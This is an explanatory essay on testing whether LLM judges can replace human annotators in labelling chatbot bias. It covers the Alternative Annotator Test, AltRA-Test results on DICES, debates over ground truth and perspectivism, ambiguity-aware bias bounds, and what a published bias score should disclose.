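An LLM judge will sometimes disagree with people, but so will any person hired to do the same work. A developer therefore needs to know whether the judge does worse than the person it would replace. The judge's score against majority labels is not enough to show this, because the score a competent person would get varies from task to task.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) shows that how often a model matches the majority label does not settle whether it can replace a human annotator. In one task, crowd workers chose which of 16 relationships connected a pair of words. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time, yet it passed the paper's test for replacing an annotator. Its score was respectable because pairs of crowd workers had agreed only 33% of the time. In another task,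 experts picked the better of two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but failed the test. Pairs of experts had agreed 66% of the time. The score was not decisive even within one task, since Gemini 1.5 Flash also matched 38% of the majority labels for word pairs but failed.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test compares the LLM with each annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the reference:

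1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as this person, and the share who gave the same label as the LLM.
3. Calculate how often the LLM did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract the LLM's rate from the person's. The LLM beats the person if the difference is below a chosen margin and a statistical test makes luck an unlikely explanation.
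5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of comparisons.
6. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 chatbot replies, the LLM is closer to the remaining annotators 12 times, the person is closer 15 times, and they tie 73 times. Counting ties for both, the LLM's rate is 85% and the person's is 88%. The 3-point difference is well within the 10-point margin, but the p-value is about 0.09, so the LLM has not beaten this person. With 300 replies in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.01, which would normally be enough. Calderon and colleagues found that an LLM often needs 100 to 150 texts to pass with a margin of 10 points, and about half as many with a margin of 20.

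They recommend a margin of 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts, because human labels cost more than an LLM's and experts' labels cost the most. This is reasonable for budgeting, but it lets the LLM fall furthest behind experts, whose labels are probably the best.

An LLM passed on nine of the ten datasets with some choice of model and prompt, but the result often depended on the exact question. In one dataset, experts rated ten aspects of the emotional support LLMs had offered queer young people. All six LLMs tested as judges passed on sensitivity, and all six failed on four other aspects. An LLM might therefore be able to replace a human annotator in rating whether a reply is insulting but not in rating whether it reinforces a stereotype.

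The basic test also has a serious weakness where bias is rare. Suppose 10% of replies are biased, and each annotator correctly labels 90% of both biased and unbiased replies. A judge that always answers "not biased" does better than an annotator who wrongly flags an unbiased reply, which happens on 9% of all replies, and worse than one who correctly flags a biased reply, which also happens on 9%. The judge therefore scores the same as the annotator overall, so with the usual margin and enough texts, it passes without finding any bias. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels, which studies of bias will usually need.

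Weak annotators can also make the test too easy. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could recruit poor annotators so that the LLM beats them, and they ask researchers to report agreement among annotators with every result. They also prove that the ideal judge under their measure for categorical labels always gives the majority label, so a judge can get a perfect score while contradicting a consistent minority every time.

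### Swapping one label in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires people who have each labelled many of the same texts. But crowdsourcing projects often have thousands of workers who label a few texts each, or don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a version that doesn't require the annotators' identities, only at least three human labels per text.

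They take a random sample of texts in which the same text can appear more than once. For each text, they draw three human labels and make a copy of this small panel in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three. They then calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels together and for all the mixed panels together:

gap = mixed-panel alpha − human alpha

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

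They repeat this 300 times with new samples. The LLM passes if the gap plus the margin is above zero in about 95% of the repetitions. The margin grows as people agree less, so the test tolerates a larger loss of agreement on subjective tasks. For panels of more than three people, the margin shrinks in proportion to the panel's size, because each label has less influence.

The judge that never finds bias would fail this test. In the example above, the human alpha is 0.39, which gives a margin of 0.06. Replacing one label in three with "not biased" lowers alpha to about 0.15, far outside the margin. Alpha corrects for label frequencies, so agreeing that most replies are not biased doesn't raise it.

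In simulations with known correct labels, LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the test 88% of the time with 100 texts and 98% with 200. Less accurate LLMs passed about 1% of the time. With two possible labels, as in many studies of bias, the more accurate LLMs passed 82% of the time with 200 texts. Hida and colleagues' 125 replies, with three labels each, would be enough to run the test, but a good judge could easily fail it.

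Real data provide some confirmation, although they concern photographs of objects, not bias. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has official labels that can serve as correct answers. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### The DICES conversations

DICES-350 is the most relevant of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues tested, although its ratings cover overall safety, not only bias. Human alpha was 0.20, so the margin was 0.08 (0.1 × 0.80), and a mixed panel needed an alpha above 0.12.

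With the default prompt, which told models to reason step by step, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a mixed-panel alpha of 0.06, which is 0.14 below the human figure and well outside the 0.08 margin. Qwen3-14B had an alpha of 0.16, only 0.04 below the human figure, but it also failed because its result varied too much between samples to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

The table shows some of the models, each with its best prompt. The third column gives the value that the gap plus the margin exceeded in 95% of samples, so a positive number means a pass. The last column gives the share of raters that the model beat in the Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 10 points.

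| Model | Highest mixed-panel alpha | Gap plus margin, lower limit | Raters beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +0.04 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | +0.03 | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | +0.01 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.19 | +0.01 | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.16 | −0.02 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | −0.03 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.10 | −0.07 | 81% |

Of the 11 models tested, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. The tests differed most on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which beat four fifths of the raters but clearly reduced the panel's agreement. We cannot tell from the data which test was right, because these conversations have no correct labels. I would trust AltRA-Test more here because most of the ratings were "safe" and it corrects for chance agreement. Omar and colleagues' simulations also favour it, though they designed both the test and the simulations, and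 three of them also created the older test.

The margin is more generous than "0.08" suggests. A panel of three contains three pairs of labels. After the swap, one pair is still human and two include the LLM. If the LLM uses each label about as often as people do, Omar and colleagues' formulas imply

mixed-panel alpha = (human alpha + 2 × LLM–person alpha) / 3

where the LLM–person alpha is the chance-corrected agreement between the LLM and one person. At the limit of 0.12, it comes to 0.08. With enough texts, a judge could therefore pass on DICES even if it agreed with people less than half as well as they agreed with one another.

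### Passing in every group

A judge can pass the test on the whole pool of raters and still fit one group badly. To check for this, Omar and colleagues ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. They drew each panel from a single group, so the judge had to be an acceptable substitute for a typical member of that group. They used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for low-quality work.

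Of the four models that had passed on the whole pool, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups. Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group exposed a misalignment that pooling had averaged out.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the groups set different standards. Latinx raters agreed with one another the most (alpha of 0.25) and white raters the least (0.14).

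| Raters | Human alpha | Margin | Mixed-panel alpha must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Black | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.164 |
| Whole pool | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| White | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.054 |

If a judge's mixed panels had an alpha of 0.15 in every group, the judge would fail among Latinx raters but, given enough data, pass among white raters, whose panels would be more consistent with it than without it. Failing among Latinx raters therefore shows only that the judge was not clearly good enough to replace one of them, not that it matched them less well than it matched others, which is the kind of gap that the studies of group alignment tried to measure.

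The failures were also narrow, with the lower limit only slightly below zero in every case. Having to pass 13 tests also makes a judge more likely to fail at least one by chance. Even so, the group test is a useful safeguard for a developer who needs a judge to work for particular users. It requires at least three labels per text from every group, far more than most bias studies collect.

### How often judges pass

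The 18 models and 20 datasets gave 201 pairs of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 of these pairs (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with at least one of the prompts tried. The higher figure somewhat overstates how well the judges did, because each had up to five attempts at the same test, which made a weak judge more likely to pass by luck.

The task usually mattered more than the prompt. Every text model passed when rating restaurant reviews from one to five stars. With the default prompt, none passed when rating the severity of hate speech, which is closer to judging bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close, with a mixed-panel alpha of 0.50 compared with 0.53 for people. This drop was within the margin of about 0.05, so the model might have passed with more than the 300 texts used.

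In 49 of the 71 default passes, adding the LLM raised the panel's agreement. For a project that needs one consistent label per text, such a judge may be better than another annotator from the same pool. But none of the 20 tasks was specifically about whether a chatbot's reply was unfair to a social group, so these passes don't justify replacing a human annotator in a study of biased outputs. Omar and colleagues recommend testing each judge on the task it will be used for.

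### What a pass can hide

An LLM can pass the test by agreeing with the larger of two groups of annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated ten annotators divided into groups with different views, in splits from nine against one to five against five. LLMs that followed the larger group usually passed, even when they made somewhat more mistakes than its members. Where one group dominated, LLMs that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even when they made fewer mistakes than people. In the nine-to-one split, the dissenter appears in only 30% of three-person panels, so an LLM that ignores this person's view seldom loses much agreement.

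A random judge can also pass if people barely agree with one another. Its agreement with any person is zero, so the formula for a mixed panel reduces to a third of the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.09, the mixed-panel alpha is 0.03, and the loss of 0.06 is within the margin of 0.09. At a human alpha of 0.20, the loss is 0.13 and the margin is only 0.08, so the random judge fails.

By this arithmetic, the two lines cross at a human alpha of about 0.13. In the simulations, random judges never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, presumably because 200 texts left too much uncertainty for a judge to pass by a small margin. They passed in 6% to 12% of runs when the human alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05.

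Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Some of the passes they report come from data below this limit. On a dataset of speech quality with a human alpha of 0.05, all seven models passed with their best prompts, so we learn very little about the models from those passes. In DICES, the human alpha was also below 0.2 in 8 of the 13 groups, so the passes in those groups deserve less weight than the pass on the whole pool.

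Errors that people and the judge share are harder to detect. If neither notices that a reply contains a coded insult, they will all label it "not biased", and replacing a person's label with the judge's won't reveal the error. Every test that uses human labels as its reference has this limitation. This is a real risk for DICES, because the company's safety experts labelled many conversations unsafe that most of the crowd had called safe. A judge that passes when tested against the crowd's labels might fail badly against the experts' labels. Recruiting annotators who know the groups under discussion would reveal some of the shared errors, but a larger sample from the same pool would not.

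Both tests also check only whether an LLM can replace one annotator, whereas many developers want to replace the whole panel. In the earlier example, a judge that was right 80% of the time was a fair substitute for any one of three equally accurate people, but their majority was right about 90% of the time. A developer who replaced all three with the judge would go from roughly 10 wrong labels in 100 to 20. Running the same judge three times would help little if it repeats its mistakes. The developer would also lose any record of which replies people disagree about.

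### Judges that look too unanimous

Higher agreement helps when a project needs one label per text, but it is a problem when the goal is to learn how people differ. Suppose three people usually split two to one over a certain kind of stereotype. An LLM judge that always agrees with the majority makes the panel more consistent but removes evidence that people disagree about the stereotype.

Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence variant for this purpose. The mixed panel's alpha may be neither much lower nor much higher than the human alpha:

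−margin < gap < margin

Failing this version doesn't mean that the judge is worse than a person. It may simply be more consistent.

The rule needs a lot of data. A margin of 10% of the human disagreement made nearly all the better simulated LLMs fail, as intended, but also made it hard for a judge just like a person to pass. With the margin at 12.5%, LLMs exactly as accurate as the simulated people passed only 7% of the time with 100 texts, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. In a typical study of biased outputs, most judges that should pass would therefore fail.

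Researchers have so far tried the equivalence variant only in simulations, but Omar and colleagues applied an older equivalence test, the Statistical Turing Test, to DICES. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed. Gemma-3-12B failed, although it passed when the test checked only for a loss of agreement. Gemma-3-12B, the only model that could replace a rater in every demographic group, may therefore make raters look more unanimous than they are.

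Even the equivalence variant only checks the amount of disagreement. A judge could keep that amount the same while disagreeing with people about the wrong texts, for instance by objecting to harmless recipes and accepting contested jokes. Omar and colleagues leave comparing the full distributions of human and LLM labels to future work.

### When either answer is defensible

Both replacement tests use one label per annotator for each text. This can make a good judge look bad when a single person finds both "biased" and "not biased" reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy.

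Suppose a study has 100 replies, of which 80 are clear and 20 could reasonably get either label. When people have to choose, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and label all 20 "not biased". Judge A also labels all 20 "not biased" but gets 10 of the clear replies wrong. Judge B gets every clear reply right but gives the other 20 the more cautious label, "biased".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
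|---|---|---|
| Agreement when everyone must choose one label | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement when everyone may mark both labels | 90% | 100% |

The second row assumes that both judges, like the people, mark both labels on the 20 doubtful replies when allowed to. Judge B is better at recognizing which labels are reasonable, but a researcher who used the forced choices would select Judge A. Mistral Small ranked low under forced choices in the toxicity task described earlier for the same reason.

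In the final version of their study, which covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the usual method selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. Forced choices should do much less harm where nearly every text has one reasonable label, or where people and judges settle doubtful cases in the same way.

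Soft labels do not solve the problem, because they also depend on how undecided raters choose. In the example above, everyone chose "not biased" on the doubtful replies, so the vote shares make these replies look unambiguous.

Guerdan and colleagues instead record the share of raters who consider each label reasonable. These shares can add up to more than 100%. For the comment discussed earlier, which 30% of raters could see either way, "toxic" is reasonable to 60% and "harmless" to 70%. The researcher collects the same information from the judge and measures how far its shares are from the raters', for example with the mean squared error.

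A children's website could then remove any comment that at least half of raters might reasonably call toxic, including this one. A forum for political debate could keep any comment that at least half might reasonably call harmless, again including this one. The same ratings support both policies, whereas a forced choice would have built one of them into the labels before either site could choose.

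Researchers could reduce the problem in the replacement tests by offering the "maybe" label described earlier, so that a judge does not fail only because it settles doubtful cases differently. The "unsure" option in DICES differs slightly, because someone may be unsure which answer is right without thinking that both are acceptable.

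## What disagreement means for a fairness ground truth

Letting annotators mark every answer they find reasonable records their views more fully, but someone still has to decide which label is correct. Researchers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth". For the reply about looks and love, a majority vote makes the ground truth "biased", while a rule that exempts criticism of society might make it "not biased".

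Researchers defend five main ways of settling disagreements about bias. Each defines "biased" differently, so what counts as a mistake also differs.

| What decides the label | "Biased" means | The label is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| A written standard | The output breaks a stated rule | The annotator misapplied the rule |
| Experts | People with relevant knowledge object | The experts overlooked something |
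| The majority | Most people in some population object | A better sample would vote the other way |
| Every annotator (perspectivism) | A recorded share of people object | Annotators were careless or misread the task |
| A chosen panel | People picked for the purpose object | The panel left out someone who should have had a say |

### A written standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking people for labels. Descriptive annotation asks for their own opinions, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but they criticize datasets that leave the choice open, because these neither survey opinion properly nor apply one rule consistently.

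In a test of how instructions affect labelling, 60 people judged whether 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Twenty said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, 20 followed detailed guidelines, and 20 received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

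The short definition did not improve agreement, so studies that define a stereotype in one sentence may not get more consistent labels by doing so. The guidelines did improve agreement, and not simply by pushing everyone toward a single answer, since the published figures imply that the rarer label made up 17% to 20% of the total in all three groups.

High agreement shows that people can follow a rule, but it does not show that the rule is good. Twenty people might agree just as well when applying guidelines that counted every mention of religion as hateful. The better argument for a written standard is that outsiders can read it, dispute it and ask for changes, which they can do only if it is public. In 2021, a whistleblower had to share the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used.

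Someone also has to choose which belief to write down, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that marginalized people may be ignored if they have no part in that choice. Guidelines can't cover every text, so annotators use their own views when no rule applies. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) partly addresses these gaps by having annotators record which guideline they relied on for each text, information that most projects lose. For the reply about looks and love, such a record might have shown that the annotators were relying on different rules.

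### Experts and majorities

Many projects let experts decide the cases that rules don't settle. The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggested that a company's experts are clearly the authority on its own policy, but less clearly on whether a reply insults someone.

The case for experts is that most people can be wrong about the same text. If only one reader in ten recognizes a coded insult, the other nine will outvote that reader even though the insult is there. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about complex cases more generally, where the people who know the right answer may be a minority.

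But experts disagree too. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they checked. For bias judgments, it is also hard to decide who the experts are. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* argues that lived experience is a form of expertise, and that researchers who dismiss it confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the group under discussion may understand a remark better than the other annotators do, in which case the average label is the prejudiced one.

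This is a good reason to recruit such people, but they won't always give one answer, as the disagreement within each group of DICES raters showed.

Majority voting is easier to justify when the question is what a community will accept. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* holds that every member's view matters when a community sets its norms. A vote among whichever annotators were available poorly reflects those views. Basile and colleagues mention a stricter method that collects at least 12 labels per item and keeps the majority label only if the majority is statistically significant. With 12 labels, that takes a vote of at least ten to two. The three annotators common in bias studies can never produce a significant majority, because even if they chose between two labels by coin toss, all three would agree a quarter of the time.

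The stricter rule discards every item without a clear winner, so a bias score based on it would leave out the most contested outputs. It also doesn't protect small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the other members of a perfectly representative panel can outvote it even when everyone in the group objects to an insult.

Yang and colleagues suggest looking at social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. Suppose that 60% of a large group and 20% of a small one consider a joke harmless, and that the large group has nine times as many members. A majority vote would choose "not biased", which satisfies 56% of people overall but only 20% of the small group. "Biased" would satisfy 40% of the large group and 80% of the small one, so a rule that protects the less satisfied group would choose it. Neither rule is more accurate, because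 they rest on different views of what people owe one another.

### Keeping every label

Perspectivists would record the disagreement instead of resolving it. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates plausible differences between labels from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct.

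Basile and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism, which collects many labels but reduces them to one, from strong perspectivism, which keeps them all when training and testing a model. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which concerns political judgments, bases the distinction on what researchers believe about correctness. Weak perspectivists believe that one answer is correct and some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivists believe that several answers can be valid. A researcher who keeps every label in order to study people's mistakes could therefore count as strong under the first definition and weak under the second.

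The main argument for keeping each annotator's label is that a majority label presents one group's opinion as objective fact, and a model trained on it then reproduces that opinion for everyone who uses it. Individual labels at least record that some annotators judged the text differently.

Soft labels also preserve annotators' prejudice. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A soft label showing that 20% of people found a slur harmless may be an accurate survey result, but it is a poor standard for an LLM judge if most of that 20% share the prejudice behind the slur.

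Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth. Annotation is often tedious and badly paid, and a tired annotator's honest reaction may have little to do with the text. How much this matters varies by project. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, while Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators did so 6.6% of the time. Valette's comparison of perspectivism with post-truth politics is less fair because, as *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* points out, even strong perspectivists accept that factual questions have correct answers.

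Having annotators rate the same item more than once can reveal fatigue but not prejudice. A bigot and a member of an insulted group may both disagree with most other annotators, yet each give the same answer every time. Their records would look equally reliable, and only the content of their judgments would show which one deserves more weight.

Perspectivists can fairly reply that keeping a label doesn't mean endorsing it. Researchers who keep individual labels can look for annotators who consistently excuse insults to one group. A majority vote hides this pattern and, if enough annotators share the prejudice, makes their judgment the ground truth.

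That reply justifies storing every label, but someone still has to decide which labels to act on. Basile et al. and Plank both describe separating error from genuine variation as an open problem. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* asks projects to state the limits of acceptable disagreement. Annotators could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Setting such limits for bias requires a written standard again, though a looser one that sometimes permits two answers.

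### A chosen panel

Gordon and colleagues accept that somebody's judgment has to prevail and ask developers to choose openly whose it will be. Their system, jury learning, trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new text. A developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four racial groups. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, who don't read the new text, and combines their predicted ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median result.

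Eighteen online community moderators designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. In the 16 responses that Gordon and colleagues could analyse, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, who were about 74% White. The juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments.

The 14% probably overstates the effect of choosing different people. The standard classifier was a different kind of model, trained on aggregated labels, so some decisions might have changed even with the original mix of annotators. Running jury learning with that original mix would have separated the two effects. The changed decisions fell on more divisive comments, where pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest, but any new model is most likely to change decisions on comments near the boundary.

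Reserving jury seats for demographic groups is also a weak way to control a verdict. In an earlier example, 45% of one group and 30% of another would call an output biased. A jury of 12 people from the stricter group would cast about five votes for "biased", so a majority vote would usually clear the output whichever group filled the seats. The jury's make-up matters most when the groups fall on opposite sides of the voting threshold.

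Gordon and colleagues themselves raise the moral objection that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. A company could also blame its jury for decisions it should answer for. They reply that developers should publish the jury's composition and let people contest it, as lawyers in American courts can contest the removal of a juror, and that the company remains responsible for what its classifier does. They claim only that the procedure is fairer, and publishing the jury's composition helps with that, but it cannot show that the jury reached a fair result.

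### Comparing treatment directly

Paired prompts, which change only the person or group named, seem to avoid these disputes. In one pair mentioned earlier, Grok 4 advised a male founder to ask for 40% of a company and a female founder to ask for 33%. A program can calculate that difference without anyone having to decide whether either answer is demeaning.

This removes some judgment, particularly when the outcome is a number, a refusal or a yes-or-no decision. Differences in tone are harder to assess because a person or an LLM judge has to rate them. Checking an LLM judge's ratings, as Eloundou and colleagues did, requires human reference labels, so researchers still have to decide whose labels to use.

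Some differences in treatment are fair. Someone with a visual impairment often needs different advice from other people, and a chatbot that recommended captions to everyone would treat users equally but fail some of them. A chatbot can also treat everyone equally badly. If it told all users that people with unusual looks cannot find love, it would still get a perfect score on a test that varied only the users' names.

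Developers therefore still have to decide what a fair result would be. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a developer who decides that a site should remove comments by Black and White users equally often. Xu and Jurgens similarly complain that comparing groups in models of annotator disagreement reveals gaps but doesn't establish which outcomes are fair. They recommend borrowing explicit criteria from machine learning research, including statistical parity and equal opportunity.

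These criteria can conflict. Suppose 5% of one group's comments and 10% of another's break a site's rules, and the moderation system removes exactly those comments. The system fails statistical parity, which requires equal removal rates, but satisfies equal opportunity, which here requires that rule-breaking comments be equally likely to be removed in both groups.

Equal opportunity also requires a correct list of the comments that deserve removal. If some of the annotators who compile that list rate African American English as toxic, a system could look fair only because it shares their prejudice. Paired prompts work best where everyone agrees that the two users should get the same thing, as with the founders' shares in a company, and help much less where people disagree about what equal treatment requires.

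### What a split vote shows

Disagreement about an output shows that these annotators do not reliably agree on one label for it under these instructions. Other annotators or other instructions might produce agreement, as the experiments with more detailed guidelines showed.

The purpose of a question can change people's answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes a study that asked some people whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. Annotators may likewise be less willing to label a reply "biased" if they know the label will get it deleted.

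A split vote does not show that every answer is equally good. Basile and colleagues cite research in which specialists grading ovarian cancer slides agreed with a kappa of only 0.25. Few people would conclude that one grade is as good as another, since a patient's treatment may depend on the grade. Poor agreement in such a case is a reason to look for better methods or more evidence.

No later test will reveal the right answer about fairness, as one can for a cancer diagnosis, but some bias judgments still rest on better reasons than others. An annotator who blames the chatbot for the user's words has made a mistake, even if the judgment is sincere. An annotator also makes a mistake by condemning a generalization about women but accepting the same one about men, without being able to say how the cases differ. Removing such mistakes may leave two defensible answers, but it will often leave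 fewer answers than there were in the raw votes.

A developer can sometimes act without settling the dispute. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* notes that annotators who seem to want opposite things may care about different qualities, and that one output can satisfy them all. The chatbot's reply about looks and love could have kept its criticism of society and added that people with unusual looks do find love, which would probably have satisfied the annotators on both sides. But measuring how often the chatbot is biased would still require a label for the original reply.

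### Reporting a range

Developers usually want to report a single rate of bias, which seems to require one label per output. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead, using what they call ambiguity-aware bounds. They count every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". For a bias rate,

lower bound = sum of (1 − A)Y / N

upper bound = sum of [(1 − A)Y + A] / N

Here N is the number of outputs. Y is 1 if an output is labeled "biased" and 0 if it is labeled "not biased". A is 1 if the output is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear.

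Suppose 10% of a chatbot's outputs are clearly biased and another 15% are contested, with a reasonable case for either label. Its bias rate is between 10% and 25%. If 14% of a second chatbot's outputs are clearly biased and another 6% are contested, its rate is between 14% and 20%. The two can't be ranked from these figures, because the first has the lower rate if none of the contested outputs count as biased (10% versus 14%), and the second does if they all count (20% versus 25%).

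The midpoints of the ranges, 17.5% and 17%, would be correct only if exactly half of the contested outputs were biased, and nothing in the data supports that share. Nakamura and colleagues likewise reject averaging over the possible labels, because the result depends on how much weight each interpretation gets.

Chatbots can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a third chatbot has 12% clearly biased outputs and 15% contested ones, for a range of 12% to 27%, which overlaps with the first chatbot's range of 10% to 25%. If the two chatbots' contested outputs are of the same kind, any consistent rule will count the same share of them as biased, and the third chatbot's rate will always be 2 percentage points higher. Researchers would have to compare the contested outputs to know whether they are of the same kind.

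A split vote alone should not make an output ambiguous for this purpose. Nakamura and colleagues have reviewers decide whether more than one label is defensible under the rules. A dissenting vote caused by inattention wouldn't make an output ambiguous, and one based on prejudice need not. Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a defensible alternative, because wrongly calling a text unambiguous makes the range too narrow. This is sensible for a researcher, but a developer with a poor score could exploit it by calling so many outputs ambiguous that no comparison was possible.

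Reviewers can't read everything, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among LLMs as a first estimate of ambiguity and correct it with a random sample:

corrected A = Â + (S / π)(A − Â)

Â is the estimate from the LLMs, S is 1 if reviewers read the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that they read it. Suppose that LLMs disagree on 12% of all outputs. In the reviewed sample, they disagree on 11% of outputs, but reviewers find 15% ambiguous. The LLMs' disagreement rate therefore understates ambiguity by about 4 points, and the corrected estimate for all outputs is 16%. The gap between the lower and upper bounds will also be 16 points.

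Nakamura and colleagues tried the method on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to test whether the Security Council's permanent members were more likely than other countries to present climate change as a security threat, and whether small island states were less likely to. Of 200 passages chosen at random for review, 24 were ambiguous. This was enough for different defensible labels to reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Two standard methods gave much more precise estimates. A reversal is not necessarily likely, because the bounds are calculated by giving each ambiguous passage its least favourable label, and no consistent reader would label them that way.

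The simple version of the bounds also assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct. GPT-5.6 Terra's many false alarms on comments that all three annotators considered harmless show that this assumption is risky for an LLM judge. In a more general version, reviewers also correct the judge's mistakes in the sample. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from ambiguity. If the first chatbot's range of 10% to 25% came from only 200 outputs, sampling error would widen it to roughly 6% to 31%.

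### What a bias score should disclose

Suppose a developer announces that an LLM judge found bias in 3% of its chatbot's replies and agrees with people 90% of the time. If the agreement figure comes from a random sample of the same replies, people must have labelled between 7% and 13% of them biased. The judge and the people differ on 10% of replies, and the judge flagged only 3%, so people flagged at least 7% that the judge did not. If people also agreed with everything the judge flagged, their total would be 13%. The announced rate is therefore less than half the rate people would have reported, although both published figures look good.

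Several of the works above list what researchers should publish about their labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* includes how a project selected its annotators, how many items each one labelled, which ones it removed and why it discarded any data. Basile and colleagues add the annotators' expertise and pay, how long the work took and how the project combined the labels. Nakamura and colleagues want the full instructions and the agreement among people, among LLMs and between the two. A reader of an LLM judge's bias score would need at least the following.

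| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full instructions for annotators and judge, including which rule takes precedence | "Biased" may mean demeaning, unequal or politically slanted |
| Where the prompts came from | A rate from deliberate provocation says little about ordinary use |
| The judge's exact version, and whether it scored its own answers | Another model, or the same one judging a rival, may give a different rate |
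| Who the annotators were, how many labelled each output and whom the project removed | The labels may reflect a narrow group, or a filter may have removed sincere dissenters |
| How the project combined labels and treated ties | The same votes can give several different bias rates |
| Counts of outputs flagged by both, by people only, by the judge only and by neither | Percent agreement can hide a judge that misses most bias |
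| Agreement among people, on the same measure as for the judge | A judge's score means little without a human comparison |
| The share of ambiguous outputs, and the bias rate with all of them counted each way | A ranking may depend entirely on these outputs |

With these details, the announcement might say that the judge flagged 3% of replies, a majority of five annotators flagged 9%, and the rate lies between 6% and 14% depending on how the ambiguous replies are counted. That version is less flattering than the original, but a reader could compare it with another company's result.

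Plank also urges researchers to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of the data. Readers could then apply a different voting rule or check whether the score changes when a particular group's labels decide it. The second check requires information about the annotators, and Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could use such records to recover private facts, such as an annotator's sexual orientation. DICES-350 kept only 13 multiracial raters, so adding age and sex could narrow a record down to one or two people. A project could reduce this risk by publishing everyone's labels but giving demographic details only for groups large enough that individuals are hard to identify.
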